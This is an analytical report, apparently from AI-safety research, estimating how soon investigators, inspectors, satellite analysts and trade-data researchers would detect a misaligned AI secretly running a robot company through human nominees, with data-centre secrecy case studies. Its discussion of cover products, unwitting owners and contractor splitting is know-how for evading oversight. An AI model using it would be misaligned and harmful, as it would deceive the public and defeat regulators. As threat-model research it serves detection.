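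A paid nominee would be semi-witting. He would probably assume his orders came from a tax evader or a criminal, but he could still tell the police that he was not really in charge and show them his messages and payments.

A good-faith owner would suit the AI better. Suppose a real entrepreneur owns the robot company, believes in it, and takes an AI's advice on almost everything. His passport is genuine and he meets the bank manager himself. He is legally the beneficial owner, so the registry and the bank would have correct information. None of the checks described here could detect the AI's influence, because they identify people and don't examine where their ideas come from.

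However, this owner could sell the company, change the product, replace the AI with a competitor's, or pay an outside engineer to examine the robots. The AI would have to keep him persuaded for years. He would also see more of the business than any of the 5,000 workers, so would be more likely to work out its purpose.

The formula with two leak rates gives a rough estimate of how much each front who knew the purpose would add to the AI's risk of exposure. At 0.4% a year, the rate for the FBI analysts, one such person would have a 0.8% chance of revealing the purpose within two years. That is probably too low for someone whose name is on the documents, since banks, tax officials and journalists would all question him and he could go to prison. At an invented rate of 10% a year, the chance would be 19% over two years and 52% over seven. With three such people, perhaps one for each site, the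 chance that at least one would reveal it within two years would be 47%.

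## What records does employing thousands of people create?

The robot company's 5,000 workers would appear in tens of thousands of documents, compared with a handful for its nominal owner, because an American employer has to report who works for it and what it pays them, and record their injuries. This assumes that all three sites in the reference case are in the United States and that the company obeys every employment law.

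| Record | Who receives it | What the reader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax returns | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Whether the company withheld and paid the right amount |
| State wage reports | State unemployment agencies | What each worker earned, in case he later claims benefits |
| New-hire reports | A state directory | Mainly parents who owe child support |
| Work-eligibility forms | The employer, which must show them to federal inspectors on request | Whether each worker may legally work in the country |
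| Accident insurance | An insurer, and usually a state agency | How dangerous each job is, and what the claims cost |
| Injury logs | The employer and the federal safety agency | Hazards that keep hurting people |
| Job advertisements | Anyone | Pay, skills and location |

Over two years, the company would file eight quarterly payroll returns with the IRS. Each quarter it would also send the states a list of about 5,000 employees and their wages, for a total of about 40,000 entries.

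Most readers of these records care about the workers or the money. Some forms ask for the employer's industry, and a maker of warehouse robots could answer truthfully. The records would show that the company exists, which is no secret in the reference case, and whether it pays its taxes. They would contain almost nothing about what the robots are really for or who instructs the owner.

The accident insurer comes closest to asking about the work itself, and may send somebody to look at the machines. It asks whether a robot arm could crush a worker assembling it, but has no reason to ask who will control the arm after the sale, since that doesn't affect the premium.

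A company that left its workers off the books would probably attract more attention than one that reported them all. When someone who has lost his job claims unemployment benefits, the state looks up his wages, and if his employer never reported any, the state has a reason to investigate. An injured worker without insurance might sue. With 5,000 workers, both would happen often.

### Two years in numbers

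Hyundai set a goal of about $58,000 a year for pay at its car complex in Georgia, according to The Current (2025), a local news site. If the robot company paid a similar average wage of $60,000, its wage bill would be $300 million a year instead of the $250 million assumed earlier. If it made 10,000 robots in its first year, wages alone would come to $30,000 per robot. A tax official might wonder how the company could afford this if it sold few robots, although many young companies pay wages with their investors' money.

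In 2025, employers had to log 2.5 injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers in manufacturing and 2.0 in construction, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). Construction had 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to the trade news site Construction Dive, compared with 3.3 for all workers in the Bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). The Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) shows that an average of 2.4% of manufacturing workers and 4.0% of construction workers left their employer each month in 2025.

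The table applies these rates to 5,000 full-time workers.

| Expected number | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable cases, if all the work is manufacturing | 125 | 250 |
| Recordable cases, if all the work is construction | 100 | 200 |
| Deaths, at the rate for all workers | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Deaths, if all the work is construction | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| People who leave, if all the work is manufacturing | 1,440 | 2,880 |
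| People who leave, if all the work is construction | 2,400 | 4,800 |

An average of 0.92 deaths over two years means about a 60% chance of at least one death. At the rate for all workers, the chance is 28%. The company's chance would probably fall between the two, since it would have to build its sites before it could use them. A new factory full of inexperienced workers might also have a higher death rate than average.

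A worker's death on the job is more likely to expose the secret than a tax return is, because a safety inspector normally visits the site and the family may hire a lawyer. Both would ask who designed the task and who ordered it done that way. If the answer was an AI system, they would ask who supervised it.

These manufacturing turnover rates are much lower than those for Oak Ridge's finished plants, so the earlier estimate of 7,900 leavers is probably too high for a modern factory. At these rates, about 1,680 of the 2,880 leavers would have resigned and 1,080 would have been laid off or dismissed. Workers who were forced out would have more reason to complain about the company. Former workers could still tell a neighbour what the place was like, even if a confidentiality agreement stopped them from passing designs to a competitor.

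### What an inspector looks for

*Broadening Slaughterhouse Inspections* (Sethi, 2025) describes a 1991 fire at a poultry plant in Hamlet, North Carolina. Locked doors trapped the workers, and 25 of them died. No worker safety inspector had visited the plant in the eleven years it had been open. A meat inspector had been there every day and had approved locking one of the doors to keep flies out.

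The meat inspector was responsible for the chicken, so he treated the door as a matter of hygiene. Three years later, the two federal agencies agreed that meat inspectors would learn to recognise dangers to workers and report them. More than twenty years after that, they had still not fully carried out the agreement, according to a government report that Sethi cites. If inspectors don't reliably report a blocked exit to the other agency, they are unlikely to report that a company's product seems odd.

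The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency responsible for worker safety, had only about 1,850 inspectors in 2022, or one for every 70,000 workers. They made 31,820 inspections that year. In proportion to its workforce, the robot company would get about a fourteenth of one inspector's time. It might get more, because OSHA often inspects after an injury or a referral.

Complaints don't always lead to action either. In 2020, during the pandemic, OSHA received more than 100 complaints about meatpacking plants and issued nine citations in response. Those complaints were about dangers that OSHA exists to prevent. A worker who reported a circuit board that nobody could explain would probably get less of a response, because making one breaks no safety rule.

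### Children on the night shift

Packers Sanitation Services cleaned meat plants overnight under contract. The Department of Labor's *More than 100 children illegally employed in hazardous jobs, federal investigation finds* (2023) reports that investigators found at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 working for the company at 13 plants in eight states. The children used caustic chemicals to clean saws and other dangerous machines.

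According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, PSSI had 17,000 employees and contracts at about 450 plants, and the department investigated 55 of those plants. Investigators found children at almost a quarter of the 55. They may have started with the most suspicious plants, so we can't infer much from this about the other 395 or so.

Some of the paperwork looked lawful. The Nebraska State Patrol said one 14-year-old's mother had supplied false documents giving the girl's age as 22, as Food Safety News' *Parents helped get 14-year-old daughter a night job cleaning at beef plant* (2023) reports. But the company's own systems had flagged some workers as minors, and it had ignored the flags. The records contained evidence of the crime, but the people who saw it worked for the company committing it. At the robot company, a misaligned AI could be the only one to read many such warnings.

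According to a court document cited by Scripps News, minors had worked for PSSI at the JBS plant in Grand Island, Nebraska, since at least 2019. The federal investigation began in August 2022, so the practice lasted at least two and a half years there, longer than the reference case. About 7,500 federal meat inspectors maintain a constant presence in roughly 800 American slaughterhouses. But they may seldom have seen the night cleaners, and they were not there to check for child labour.

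School officials in the town told an investigator it was "common knowledge" that schoolchildren worked at the plant, according to KCUR (2022), a public radio station in Kansas City. Pupils came to class exhausted, and some had chemical burns. KCUR reports that the investigation began with a police tip about a burned child, while CBS News reports that it began with a middle school's concerns about its students. Both could be true if the school went to the police.

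The employment records became useful once the Department of Labor had a specific accusation. Funk (2022) reports for the Associated Press that investigators had only begun to review thousands of pages of them when the department first took PSSI to court. The next day, a judge ordered the company to stop. In its announcement of the case, the department also alleged that PSSI had intimidated young workers and had deleted or altered employment files, which would mean the company saw those files as a threat.

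The case shows that officials may not soon notice what a large employer is doing wrong. The robot company would probably be harder to catch, because anyone can recognise a 13-year-old in a slaughterhouse, and employing one there is plainly illegal, while nobody would see anything wrong in fitting a motor. On the other hand, some families depended on the children's wages and had a reason to keep quiet. The robot company's workers would have less reason to protect their employer if they came to suspect it.

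### The raid in Georgia

On 4 September 2025, federal agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building near Savannah and detained 475 people, more than 300 of them Korean. The plant was part of a publicly known $7.6 billion site that Georgia had supported with nearly $2 billion in tax relief. According to The Current, the agent in charge said the raid followed a criminal investigation of several months. He said his team had presented interviews and documents to a court to obtain the warrant.

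The agents were looking for evidence of illegal hiring at the battery company and five other firms that officials called subcontractors. According to Fortune (2025), they wanted personnel files, payroll and bank account information, and employment records for current and former workers. Ten federal agencies took part, including the FBI and IRS criminal investigators. Officials who normally read an employer's records separately can therefore combine them once they suspect a crime.

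At the robot company, a search like this could expose who really gave the orders, even if the agents were investigating visas. They might ask the nominal owner to explain payments or instructions that he did not understand. A hidden employer would be safest hiring only people with a clear right to work and keeping perfect forms, which the law also requires.

Even that might not be enough, because agents can raid a company that has done much less wrong than they suspected. Whatever the truth of the allegations, no one had faced charges over the raid on a Hyundai plant in Georgia a year later, according to The Korea Times' *LG, Hyundai distance themselves from workers' legal actions over Georgia raid* (2026). Some of the Korean workers said they held valid business visas. The warrant named four targets, none of them among the Koreans the agents detained (CBS News' *South Korean workers detained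 in Georgia Hyundai plant raid file claims* (2026)).

Hyundai's political connections did not prevent the raid either. Semafor's *Hyundai-LG opening battery plant after US ICE raid causes monthslong delays* (2026) reports that Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the White House chief of staff and Georgia's governor had both called to tell him they had not known about it. The raid delayed the plant, but it was ready to open the following April. Hyundai could fly in more engineers from Korea to catch up, and the South Korean government negotiated the workers' release. The robot company would have no government to help it, and a similar search might end its project.

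Still, the published accounts contain no sign that the agents examined what the plant made. They had no reason to, since everyone knew it would make batteries. A believable product would similarly protect the robot company, although agents would leave with papers that someone might later read for another purpose.

### Contractors and informal work

Splitting the work among contractors would change who files the records. If fifty firms each employed 100 people, no single payroll return would show a workforce of 5,000, and each firm could honestly describe its own small part of the job without knowing the rest. It would also make it less clear who was responsible, as it did in Georgia, where the company that runs Hyundai's car complex said it was not responsible for what its suppliers did on the site.

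But each contractor has its own owner, accountant and insurer, and the AI would not control any of them. A contractor might also break the law for its own reasons and bring investigators to the site, even if the robot company's own records were in perfect order. Before the raid, The Current had reported that several key suppliers at the Georgia complex were failing to report deaths and injuries to the federal safety agency.

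Where many people work without written contracts and inspectors are rare, most of the records in the first table might not exist, and their absence would not look strange. An AI hiring there would still have to pay people. Bank transfers and mobile payments leave records with another company, while cash requires trusted people to carry it and hand it out every week. Those people would know how many workers there were and where the money came from, which may be more than an American tax office would learn from a properly completed return.

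## How do outsiders find out who is behind a secretive data center or factory?

The robot company would leave records well before its first payday, because it would need land, permits, water and power for its three sites. Large technology companies often arrange these for new data centers without giving their names, so their projects show how long a builder can stay anonymous while neighbours and reporters try to identify it.

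### How a company builds without its name

Usually a shell company buys or reserves the land, officials refer to the project by a code name, and officials and landowners sign nondisclosure agreements. One builder may use several shell companies. In Midlothian, Texas, Google used Sharka to negotiate tax breaks and site plans and Jet Stream LLC to negotiate for the land, according to VentureBeat (2019).

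Three men offered a family doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm, 35 times what he had paid for it in 1988, but he could find out who was paying only by signing a nondisclosure agreement (Quartz, 2026, citing an NBC News investigation). *Kentucky could be on the eve of a data center boom* (Niemeyer, 2025) describes what seems to be the same farm. Its owner, Tim Grosser, refused to sell or sign, but some of his neighbours agreed to purchase options, which reserve land for a possible later sale. The offers came through the county's top elected official and its economic development director, who would say only that a "Fortune 100" company was interested.

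Nondisclosure agreements are common. Sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed in Virginia, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Reporters in Louisiana found that elected officials had signed at least 54 since early 2024, although not all concerned data centers. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times as *Google reaped millions in tax breaks as it secretly expanded* (2019), found that Google had negotiated through shell companies in five of the six data center localities that answered records requests.

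The companies have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. Landowners ask for more when they know the buyer is rich, and competitors may learn from a company's plans. Wes Cummins, who runs the developer Applied Digital, says news of a large new site can move a company's share price, so an official who passed it on might break insider trading rules without realising it. He admits that the agreements feel "sneaky to people".

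### The records a site leaves

| Record | What it usually discloses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deed | The land and the buyer's name, which may be a shell's | After the sale |
| Power request | How much electricity the site needs, and by when | Often years before it opens |
| Zoning application | Location, size and general use | Before a public hearing |
| Tax-break filing | The value of the tax break, and the investment and jobs promised | Around the public vote |
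| Water permit | The permit holder and the volume allowed | Before pumping starts |
| Air permit | The generators and their expected emissions | Normally before they are installed |
| Building registration | Address, floor area, cost and dates | Shortly before construction |

Most of these records reveal more about the site than about its owner. Outsiders can sometimes trace a shell company to its parent by comparing corporate filings, which matters more now that American companies don't have to report their owners to the federal government. In Mount Orab, Ohio, a company called DB Stu had local officials sign a nondisclosure agreement. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reports that DB Stu's filings also listed Toreak Acquisition Corp., a name that appears in documents from several of Meta's data center companies. This method worked because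 Meta had used the same intermediary before, a pattern that a hidden owner with only one company would not leave.

Deeds can also be filed too late to help outsiders. In July 2025 the mayor of Carrollton, Kentucky, signed an option to sell 340 acres of public land for a data center. Nobody recorded the option with the deeds, and the council's minutes mentioned only private discussions of unnamed properties. The developers announced their plans a year later, according to WKMS's *Neighbors to Kentucky hyperscale data centers demand transparency* (2026).

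Power requests tend to come earlier, because a utility may need years to supply the power. In May 2025 the cooperative that serves Mason County's part of Kentucky reported that an unnamed customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts by 2028 (WEKU (2025)). In Arizona, filings with the state's utility regulator showed that the local utility planned to supply about 286 megawatts to a development called Project Blue, according to Construction Reporter's *Controversial Project Blue in Arizona Has Amazon Connection, Says Report*.

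Water records can reveal something about a site's design. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that Bobcat Tucson Water LLC has permits to pump about 31 million gallons a year for Project Blue. A county supervisor had put the original plan at nearly 2 million gallons a day, more than twenty times as much. The difference reflects a change from water cooling to air cooling. Google persuaded officials in Lenoir, North Carolina, to treat its water and energy use there as trade secrets, because competitors could use the figures to infer details of its technology.

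Air permits help outsiders only if the company applies for them. SpaceX failed to get federal permits for more than 50 gas turbines in Mississippi that power its data centers, according to a Reuters investigation cited in KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). Neighbours noticed the noise and fumes anyway, and a civil rights group is suing on their behalf.

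Building records may keep using a shell company's name even after the owner is publicly known. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2019) lists a 288,000-square-foot building in Midlothian, which would cost $300 million, as the Sharka Data Center. The city had named Google as the company behind it the year before.

### Disney in Florida

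In November 1963 Walt Disney decided to build a second park in central Florida. At first only seven people at his company knew about the project, according to Vagnini's *How Walt Disney World Found Its Home in Florida*. One of them, the lawyer Bob Foster, began acquiring the land in April 1964 under the name Bob Price. Disney used nine front companies, according to Florida Memory, the state archive's website. It eventually bought more than 27,000 acres for about $5 million. The price of every remaining lot would have soared if the owners had known who was buying, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *How Disney used shell companies to start its Magic Kingdom* (2016).

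The land purchases became public before the buyer's identity did. On 27 May 1965 the Miami Herald reported a "giant land deal" near Orlando, and people guessed that the land was for an atomic energy laboratory or a "Disneyland East" (Miami Herald's *The secret Florida land deal that became Walt Disney World*). The buyers encouraged some of the wrong guesses. For example, Foster's property consultant sent people postcards of Boeing aircraft from Seattle, and newspapers soon named Boeing as the buyer.

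The land sales had shown reporters that there was a secret buyer, and Emily Bavar of the Orlando Sentinel identified him by asking Walt Disney himself during a press visit to his studio. He avoided the question, but he knew a surprising amount about Florida's climate and tourist numbers for someone who claimed to have no interest in building there. Her newspaper named Disney on 24 October, about 18 months after Foster started buying, and the governor confirmed it the next day. A person who fronted for an AI could also reveal too much in an interview.

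### Google in Midlothian

Google's representatives first approached Midlothian officials in 2016, using a code name, and asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement before revealing who they represented. A year later, they told the officials it was Google. Sharka, the company Google used for the project, registered with the state around January 2018, and in May the city approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for it. The city publicly named Google in July, after approving the project.

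The public did not know Google was involved for one and a half to two and a half years after its first approach, but only for about six months after Sharka was registered. Outsiders did not have to work out the name, because the city released it once residents could no longer influence the vote. The editor of the local paper was sure that people would have objected if they had known earlier.

### Project Blue in Tucson

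In 2023 Pima County, Arizona, promised to keep Amazon Web Services' role in Project Blue secret for five years or until the project was finished. If someone requested the records, the county had to give the company ten days' notice so it could ask a court to block their release (AZ Luminaria, 2025). The county's supervisors approved the sale of 290 acres to the developer, Beale Infrastructure, on 17 June 2025.

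AZ Luminaria, a local news site, requested documents on 7 July. About two weeks later it published a one-page county memo from 2023 that named Amazon. The county administrator said staff should have blacked out the name, and the Arizona Daily Star reports that officials called the release a mistake. The public learned the name about five weeks after the vote on the land, and one and a half to two and a half years after the county signed the agreement. Tucson's mayor said she hadn't known either.

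Partly because of the secrecy, the city council voted unanimously on 6 August against annexing the site. Annexation would have given the site city water. Beale changed the cooling system and went ahead anyway, and it now expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2028.

It was also uncertain whether Amazon would use the site. Amazon said it had no commitment to the project, and Beale insisted that "there is no company behind Project Blue other than Beale Infrastructure". The Arizona Daily Star later reported, citing its sources, that Amazon had left and Beale was negotiating with Meta. An outsider who correctly identified the future user in 2025 could therefore have been wrong a few months later.

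### When residents can't force an answer

Residents of Mason County, Kentucky, tried to identify the company behind a data center, and in August 2025 one of them asked for all the county's records about it. The county released some meeting minutes and withheld the rest. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-265* (2025) upheld the withholding, because Kentucky lets agencies withhold records about a possible new business that has not yet disclosed its interest. The county accepted that an application for a permit or a zoning change would have to be public.

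The zoning process did not reveal the company's name either. At a hearing in March 2026, the developer's lawyer would say only that the builder was a "Fortune 500 tech company", according to WCPO. Residents sued, but in May the county rezoned 28 properties for a company it still had not named (WEKU's *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* (2026)).

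On 13 October the county approved an agreement with Chrisham LLC and announced that Meta owned the company, according to WVXU's *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (2026). By then the project had been in preparation for about two years.

| Case | Starting point | Public identification | Delay | How the name came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, Florida | Buying began, April 1964 | October 1965 | About 18 months | A reporter questioned Walt Disney |
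| Google, Midlothian | First approach, 2016 | July 2018 | 1.5 to 2.5 years | The city announced it after approval |
| Project Blue, Tucson | Secrecy agreement, 2023 | July 2025 | 1.5 to 2.5 years | The county released a memo by mistake |
| Meta, Mason County | Project began, about 2024 | October 2026 | About two years | The county announced it with the final agreement |

Public objections clearly helped to reveal the name in only one of these four cases, Tucson, where the controversy led reporters to ask for the records. In Midlothian and Mason County, officials kept the secret for as long as the company wanted. Many people can evidently keep such a secret. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated a data center deal signed secrecy agreements. Residents heard rumours but could not confirm them. However, these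 officials believed they were helping to bring jobs to the area, and they might have behaved differently had they learned that the buyer was a misaligned AI.

### Attempts to limit the agreements

Legislators in several states, including Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio, have introduced bills to ban nondisclosure agreements for data centers. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor banned the agencies he oversees from using them for these projects. Pima County now requires all the details of a project, including who will use the site, to be public 90 days before the supervisors vote. Big Rapids Township in Michigan has forbidden its employees and elected officials to sign nondisclosure agreements on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute.

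Louisiana's economic development secretary argues that companies would not talk to the state without nondisclosure agreements. But officials in the state's West Feliciana Parish secured a $10 billion data center without signing any, and published its land, water and power agreements online. This example shows that secrecy isn't always necessary, though other companies might not accept the same openness.

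Rules like Pima County's would let outsiders learn a builder's name months earlier, but the robot company could comply by naming its nominal owner.

### What people learn from the name

Once residents know which company is building, they mostly ask about water, noise, electricity bills and the value of their homes. The answers would not reveal what the servers are for. In these cases, none of the people who identified the company went on to check whether it would use the site as it claimed. Google and Meta are known to run data centers, so the stated purpose was believable, as it was at the battery plant in Georgia.

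The secrecy itself would not have alarmed the authorities much either, since unnamed buyers do not stand out in a county that is used to them. Mason County rezoned the land without telling the public who wanted it, and its officials defended this as normal.

Local approval could still obstruct a hidden project, because residents can delay a site or deny it water without knowing its real purpose. Approval also takes time. In Rapides Parish, the data center could begin operating in mid-2027, two and a half years after the first agreements in December 2024. Project Blue will have taken at least five years. The two years in the reference case are therefore probably too short for a large new server site, and a longer project would give outsiders more chances to notice something wrong.

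Outsiders might start with the site's size, which is harder to hide than its owner. The 2.2 gigawatts that the Kentucky utility reported in May 2025 matched the project that Meta confirmed 17 months later. If a maker of warehouse robots asked for far more electricity than its stated business needed, the utility would have reason to ask why, even if every name on the application was genuine.

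## What can satellite images and trade data show of an undeclared plant?

Even without a utility's help, outsiders can check whether a site's size fits its stated business, because satellites can photograph a large plant's buildings, generators and cooling equipment, which usually stand in the open. This is a form of open-source intelligence, findings drawn from public or commercially sold material such as satellite images, permits and trade data.

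### What the images resolve

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show a large new roof but not a car. Companies now routinely sell images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, which have about 1,100 pixels in the area covered by one Sentinel-2 pixel.

| Image | Width of one pixel | Availability | What an analyst can make out |
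|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical, from Sentinel-2 | 10 metres | Frequent, if there is no cloud | Cleared land and large new roofs |
| Commercial optical | 25 to 50 centimetres | Up to once a day, if there is no cloud | Vehicles, generators and cooling units |
| Free thermal, from Landsat 8 | 100 metres | Only without cloud | Heat from very large sources |
| Commercial thermal, from HotSat-2 | 3.5 metres | Day and night | Probably which buildings and machines are hot |
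| Radar | Varies | Day and night, through cloud | Ground that has changed between two passes |

*Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that some companies can photograph the whole globe every day at a resolution of 50 centimetres. Around 2010, most companies sold images with a resolution not much better than one metre, which was enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to tell its type. HotSat-2 has been in orbit only since March 2026, so analysts have had little time to learn what it can show.

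Price still limits who can use the best images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars.

### Measuring one data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute estimates the power of data centers from the outside. One example is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which the institute already had in an earlier database. Free Sentinel-2 images showed when the land was cleared, when work on each building started and when the roofs were finished. A sharper commercial image showed rows of rectangular units, each with 24 fans, which the researchers recognised as air-cooled chillers.

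They count cooling units because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on features such as the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

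IT power is the power the computers and their network draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's maximum power divided by the computers' maximum power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

The researchers had six estimates of the total power per building at Abilene, some from reported figures and others from their own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

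Such close agreement isn't typical. In theory, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare its predictions with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of it, and it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These results may make the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to tune the model. The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

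On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, and most of those it lists are in the United States, so the remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden. But it usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or other databases, and it acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of them.

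### Checking what a builder claims

Images can also show whether a builder's announcements are true. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image taken 18 days earlier. The visible steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Optimistic publicity seems likelier than deceit.

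An analyst could check the robot company's announcements in the same way. If the company claimed one assembly hall and an image showed three, somebody might ask what the other two were for. But companies expand and exaggerate for many reasons, so the analyst would probably not suspect a hidden purpose.

### Domes in the desert

In 2021 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists came across a Chinese state television video of a military exercise. He matched details in it to satellite images and located a 1,000-square-kilometre missile training area that nobody had publicly identified. China was building new types of missile silo there under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts. The domes protected the silos from desert weather and hid them from satellites.

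Within a month, Korda and other researchers had used the domes to find three more fields across northern China, with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the discoveries. The domes hid the individual silos but made the programme as a whole easier to find, presumably because little else in that desert looked like them.

Analysts can find secret sites over a large area if the sites share a distinctive feature and the surroundings are fairly empty. The three sites in the reference case would probably meet neither condition. The search also began with a video that China itself had broadcast.

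### The turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened the Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024, and brought in gas turbines to help power it. Commercial satellite images already showed the number of turbines that summer, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024). In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines.

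The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) reports that aerial photographs in April showed 35 turbines at the datacenter, although local officials had claimed that only 15 were running. The turbines have a capacity of 422 megawatts, about as much as a nearby public power plant. Ordinary photographs couldn't show how many were running, but thermal images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook. The thermal camera was on an aircraft, not a satellite, and the people who sent it knew exactly where to look.

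The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but the law center says the company had no permit when the photographs appeared. The law center is probably right, since county officials were arguing that the turbines didn't need permits. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, the county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025.

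The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says xAI removed the extra turbines only after it got this permit. By October, a satellite image showed 12 turbines. The photographs had proved within a few days what was there, but the authorities took months to act because they disagreed about whether it was illegal.

Documents gave the better count of turbines at xAI's next site. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reports that emails released by a state regulator in 2026 listed 59 turbines without federal permits, about double the number xAI had acknowledged. Reuters couldn't locate two of them.

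### What trade records can add

A plant also has to buy equipment, and if the equipment crosses a border, customs officials record it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) that searched public trade data for companies that might be dealing illegally in nuclear materials and equipment. Illegal traders often use front companies and forged documents, but they still ship goods and move money through ordinary channels.

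The two organisations applied machine learning to more than four million records and got 50 new leads for people to review. Their methods also found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches. During the study, the US government added at least ten of those they had identified to an export control list. This is fairly strong evidence that trade data can expose a front. However, they also found that trade patterns differ between regions and that the data are patchy.

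The analysts in that project had the advantage of knowing which goods a nuclear programme needs. A robot plant would buy or make motors, gearboxes, bearings, batteries and sensors, and it would need machine tools to cut metal parts. This estimate assumes that each robot has 30 powered joints, so 10,000 robots would need 300,000 motors and as many gearboxes. A company that made 10,000 robots in its first year and 20,000 in its second would need 900,000 of each in total.

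Suppliers would notice a customer of that size, since Cotra estimates that the world now makes perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. But the company says it makes robots, so its orders would fit its cover story. Trade data might show a problem only if the quantities didn't match, for example if the company imported gearboxes for 10,000 robots and sold 2,000. Gearboxes from a domestic supplier would not appear in customs records. Orders for some very precise machine tools might attract attention, because these tools can also make weapons parts and governments control their export.

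The chips in the server site would be easier to trace than the motors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only a few companies can make or package advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is not evidence that one exists. But the robot company could buy its chips openly under its own name.

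### Sites that images may miss

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared images particularly promising for finding hidden data centers, because computers give off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect hidden sites to be hard to detect and prefer to track chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices attached to the chips and whistleblower programmes.

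Whether satellite images reveal a data center depends largely on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centers in these images. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on a much larger building. The cooling units of a one-megawatt site look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-metre container.

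Those results come from a single study of sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think one could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody tried to hide them. Some large sites are hard to recognise even without concealment. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips and have no obvious fans outside.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a seabed site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. The site might release 200 megawatts of heat, but the sea would spread this out. Even if the heat stayed in a band of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming to about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. The water in a calm lake could warm by 0.7°C to 2.4°C, which would be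 easier to detect.

Teague and colleagues still think such a site is an unlikely choice, because building it would be conspicuous. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it would need. Its computers would also need constant repair. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training about every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a data center inside an ordinary industrial building would be much easier to hide.

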